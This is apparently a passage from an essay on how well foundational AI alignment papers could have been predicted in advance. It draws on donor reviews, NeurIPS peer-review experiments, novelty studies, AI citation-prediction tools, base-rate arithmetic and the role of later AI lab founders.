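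Larks was also the donor who praised the preferences paper a year later. They at first thought Christiano's plans for training AI systems in repeated rounds had little in common with mainstream machine learning, but changed their mind as more practical work appeared. In December 2018 they described at least seven papers as excellent, including those on debate and amplification. They were less enthusiastic about DeepMind's reward modeling agenda, where the team's choice of focus seemed more newsworthy than the ideas.

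The 2016 top five and the 2018 favourites together include at least twelve papers, three of which are among the foundational results. That is a respectable record for someone who wasn't trying to predict adoption, but most of the picks did not become foundational. Even with a year's hindsight, LessWrong's annual vote left the logit lens out of its final round because nobody had written a review of it.

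### What conference reviewers can detect

Machine learning conferences ask thousands of experts to make similar judgments every year. For the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence had two separate committees review the same set of papers, about 10% of the submissions. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, though this share is uncertain because the sample was small.

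Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, explained the disagreement with a simple model of the scores:

y_ij = f_i + b_j + ε_ij

Here y_ij is reviewer *j*'s score for paper *i*, f_i is the part of the score that all the paper's reviewers share, b_j is how generous reviewer *j* generally is, and ε_ij is that reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. The variance of f was 1.28 and that of ε was 1.27, so after correcting for generosity, about half of the variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers didn't share.

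Cortes and Lawrence then compared the scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later, using logarithms so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate.

| Score | Papers | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, accepted papers | 414 | 0.05, not significant |
| Likely impact, accepted papers | 414 | 0.16 |
| Reviewers' confidence, accepted papers | 414 | 0.25 |
| Quality, rejected papers they could trace | 680 | 0.22 |

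Even the best of these predictors, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, accounts for only about 6% of the variation in citations (0.25²). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this confidence reflects clear writing. The conference had already rejected low-scoring papers, which left less variation to explain and probably lowered the correlations among accepted papers. But people looking for future foundational results face the same difficulty, because they also have to choose among papers that all look good. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

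The impact score came from a question that asked reviewers whether a paper was different enough to have a major impact or "incremental and unlikely to have much impact". The question was poorly designed because neither answer fit a paper like the preferences paper, which was incremental and had a major impact.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version of the experiment at NeurIPS 2021. The two committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, compared with the 35% expected if they had accepted papers at random. They agreed much less on which papers were best. One committee chose 29 papers for special presentations and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists, compared with about one expected by chance. Researchers weren't reliable judges of their own papers either, since co-authors disagreed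 about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better.

### Novelty and predictions by AI models

A reader might look for novelty instead. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that nobody had combined before. Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being among the top 1% most cited in their field and year, according to the researchers' summary for Social Science Space. A paper that would otherwise have a 1% chance would therefore have about a 1.4% chance. Novel papers also took longer to become highly cited. LSE's *bias against novelty in science* (2016) reports that moderately novel papers were significantly more likely to be top cited only after at least nine years. It also reports that highly novel papers appeared in journals with an 18% lower impact factor.

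Novelty would have been a poor predictor of which alignment results became foundational. Several were familiar methods that someone had made practical or easy to use. Others had published work on learning from pairwise choices years earlier, and a game between a robot and the person who can switch it off was a more original idea. The logit lens also had a published predecessor. These works might rank differently on Wang and colleagues' novelty measure, which is based only on references.

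Several groups have tried to predict impact with AI models. *MIRAI* (2026) describes an earlier system that predicted citations for computational linguistics papers with a rank correlation of 0.436, where 1 is a perfect ordering. That is higher than the correlations for NeurIPS reviewers' scores, but the two aren't directly comparable because the reviewers' correlations for accepted papers exclude rejected work. A system can also rank ordinary papers fairly well and still miss the few that matter most.

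The newest systems use more than the text. *LLM4Impact* (2026) uses a language model to predict a paper's citation counts in future years from its title, abstract, venue, institution, authors and references. It also examines how the predictions respond to changes in the authors, venue, year or references. This check matters because a system could predict citations well just by recognising famous names. Name recognition would have helped little with the logit lens, whose author used a pseudonym.

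Style can mislead such systems too. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) cites a study of 4.3 million papers in which those with longer abstracts tended to have more citations in almost every journal. A model could learn that pattern without learning anything about the research. Testing these systems on old papers is also difficult, because a language model trained on recent text may have been trained on evidence of which papers became famous. It would then be judging them with hindsight, like Fischhoff's students who had read the outcome.

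### Good signs and low base rates

Even a feature that clearly separates successes from failures will mostly pick failures if successes are rare. Suppose 5% of 1,000 alignment papers become foundational, and some feature marks 80% of those and 30% of the rest. It marks 40 of the 50 foundational papers and 285 of the other 950. A marked paper's chance of becoming foundational is then

40 / (40 + 285) ≈ 12%

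A paper without the feature has about a 1.5% chance of becoming foundational. The feature is useful to a funder, who could support only papers that have it and get 80% of the successes while paying for a third of the work. But a prediction that a particular paper with the feature will become foundational will be wrong about seven times out of eight.

If the features were independent, a second, equally predictive feature would raise the chance to 27% for a paper with both, and a third would raise it to about 50%. But real features overlap. Work that uses mainstream technology is also more likely to come with code that others can run, so the second feature adds less than this calculation suggests.

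A feature also stops being informative once nearly all papers have it. In 2016 a lot of alignment work was abstract theory, so running experiments on ordinary neural networks set a paper apart. If all foundational papers have a feature but so do 95% of the rest, a paper with that feature has a 5.2% chance of being foundational, barely above the original 5%. Most alignment research now uses standard models, so the best sign from 2016 to 2018 would be of little use to a reader in 2026.

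### The influence of later laboratory leaders

Nine of the eleven foundational results had a contributor who had founded, or later founded, a leading AI company, compared with two of the six in the comparison group. This feature is not in the table, but it separates the groups about as well as mainstream technology does. Ilya Sutskever, who worked on the 2013 adversarial examples paper, co-founded OpenAI. Amodei and Olah co-founded Anthropic, and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg worked on the preferences paper and the reward modeling agenda. The two foundational results without such a contributor were the logit lens and goal misgeneralization.

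These results may have become foundational because their creators gained the power to promote them. People who run a laboratory decide which methods it uses, whom it hires and what new staff read. They can also fund experiments that others can't. Much of the history of human feedback research comes from Christiano's own recollections, so the record of what mattered depends partly on the people who succeeded.

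Power alone doesn't explain which results caught on, because the same people also produced work that didn't. Legg worked on both the gridworlds and the 2018 impact measure. Leike, who later led alignment research at OpenAI, was the lead author of one of the theoretical papers in Larks's top five for 2016. Alex Turner developed another impact measure before he helped popularise activation steering, which far more people took up. In each case, the idea that spread was easier to use on the models people already had.

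The founders' power also doesn't easily explain why rivals adopted their work. DeepSeek had no reason to train on human preferences out of loyalty to OpenAI, and academics at Stanford developed DPO. Prestige alone wasn't enough to get a result widely adopted. Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and his Berkeley centre started with more than $5 million, but cooperative inverse reinforcement learning remained mostly a subject for theorists.

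Influence and usefulness are hard to separate because the companies that could promote a method also had the large models that made it work. One test would be to count how often a result was important to people who had never worked with its creators. *Crystal* (Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026) presents a tool that could help, which uses a language model to rank all the works a paper cites by how much they influenced it. Its rankings closely matched later Test of Time awards in computational linguistics, but this only shows that the tool can identify influence afterwards.

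Readers in 2016 could hardly have used the future power of OpenAI's and Anthropic's founders as a sign that their research would matter. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out that June, when OpenAI was about six months old and Anthropic didn't exist.
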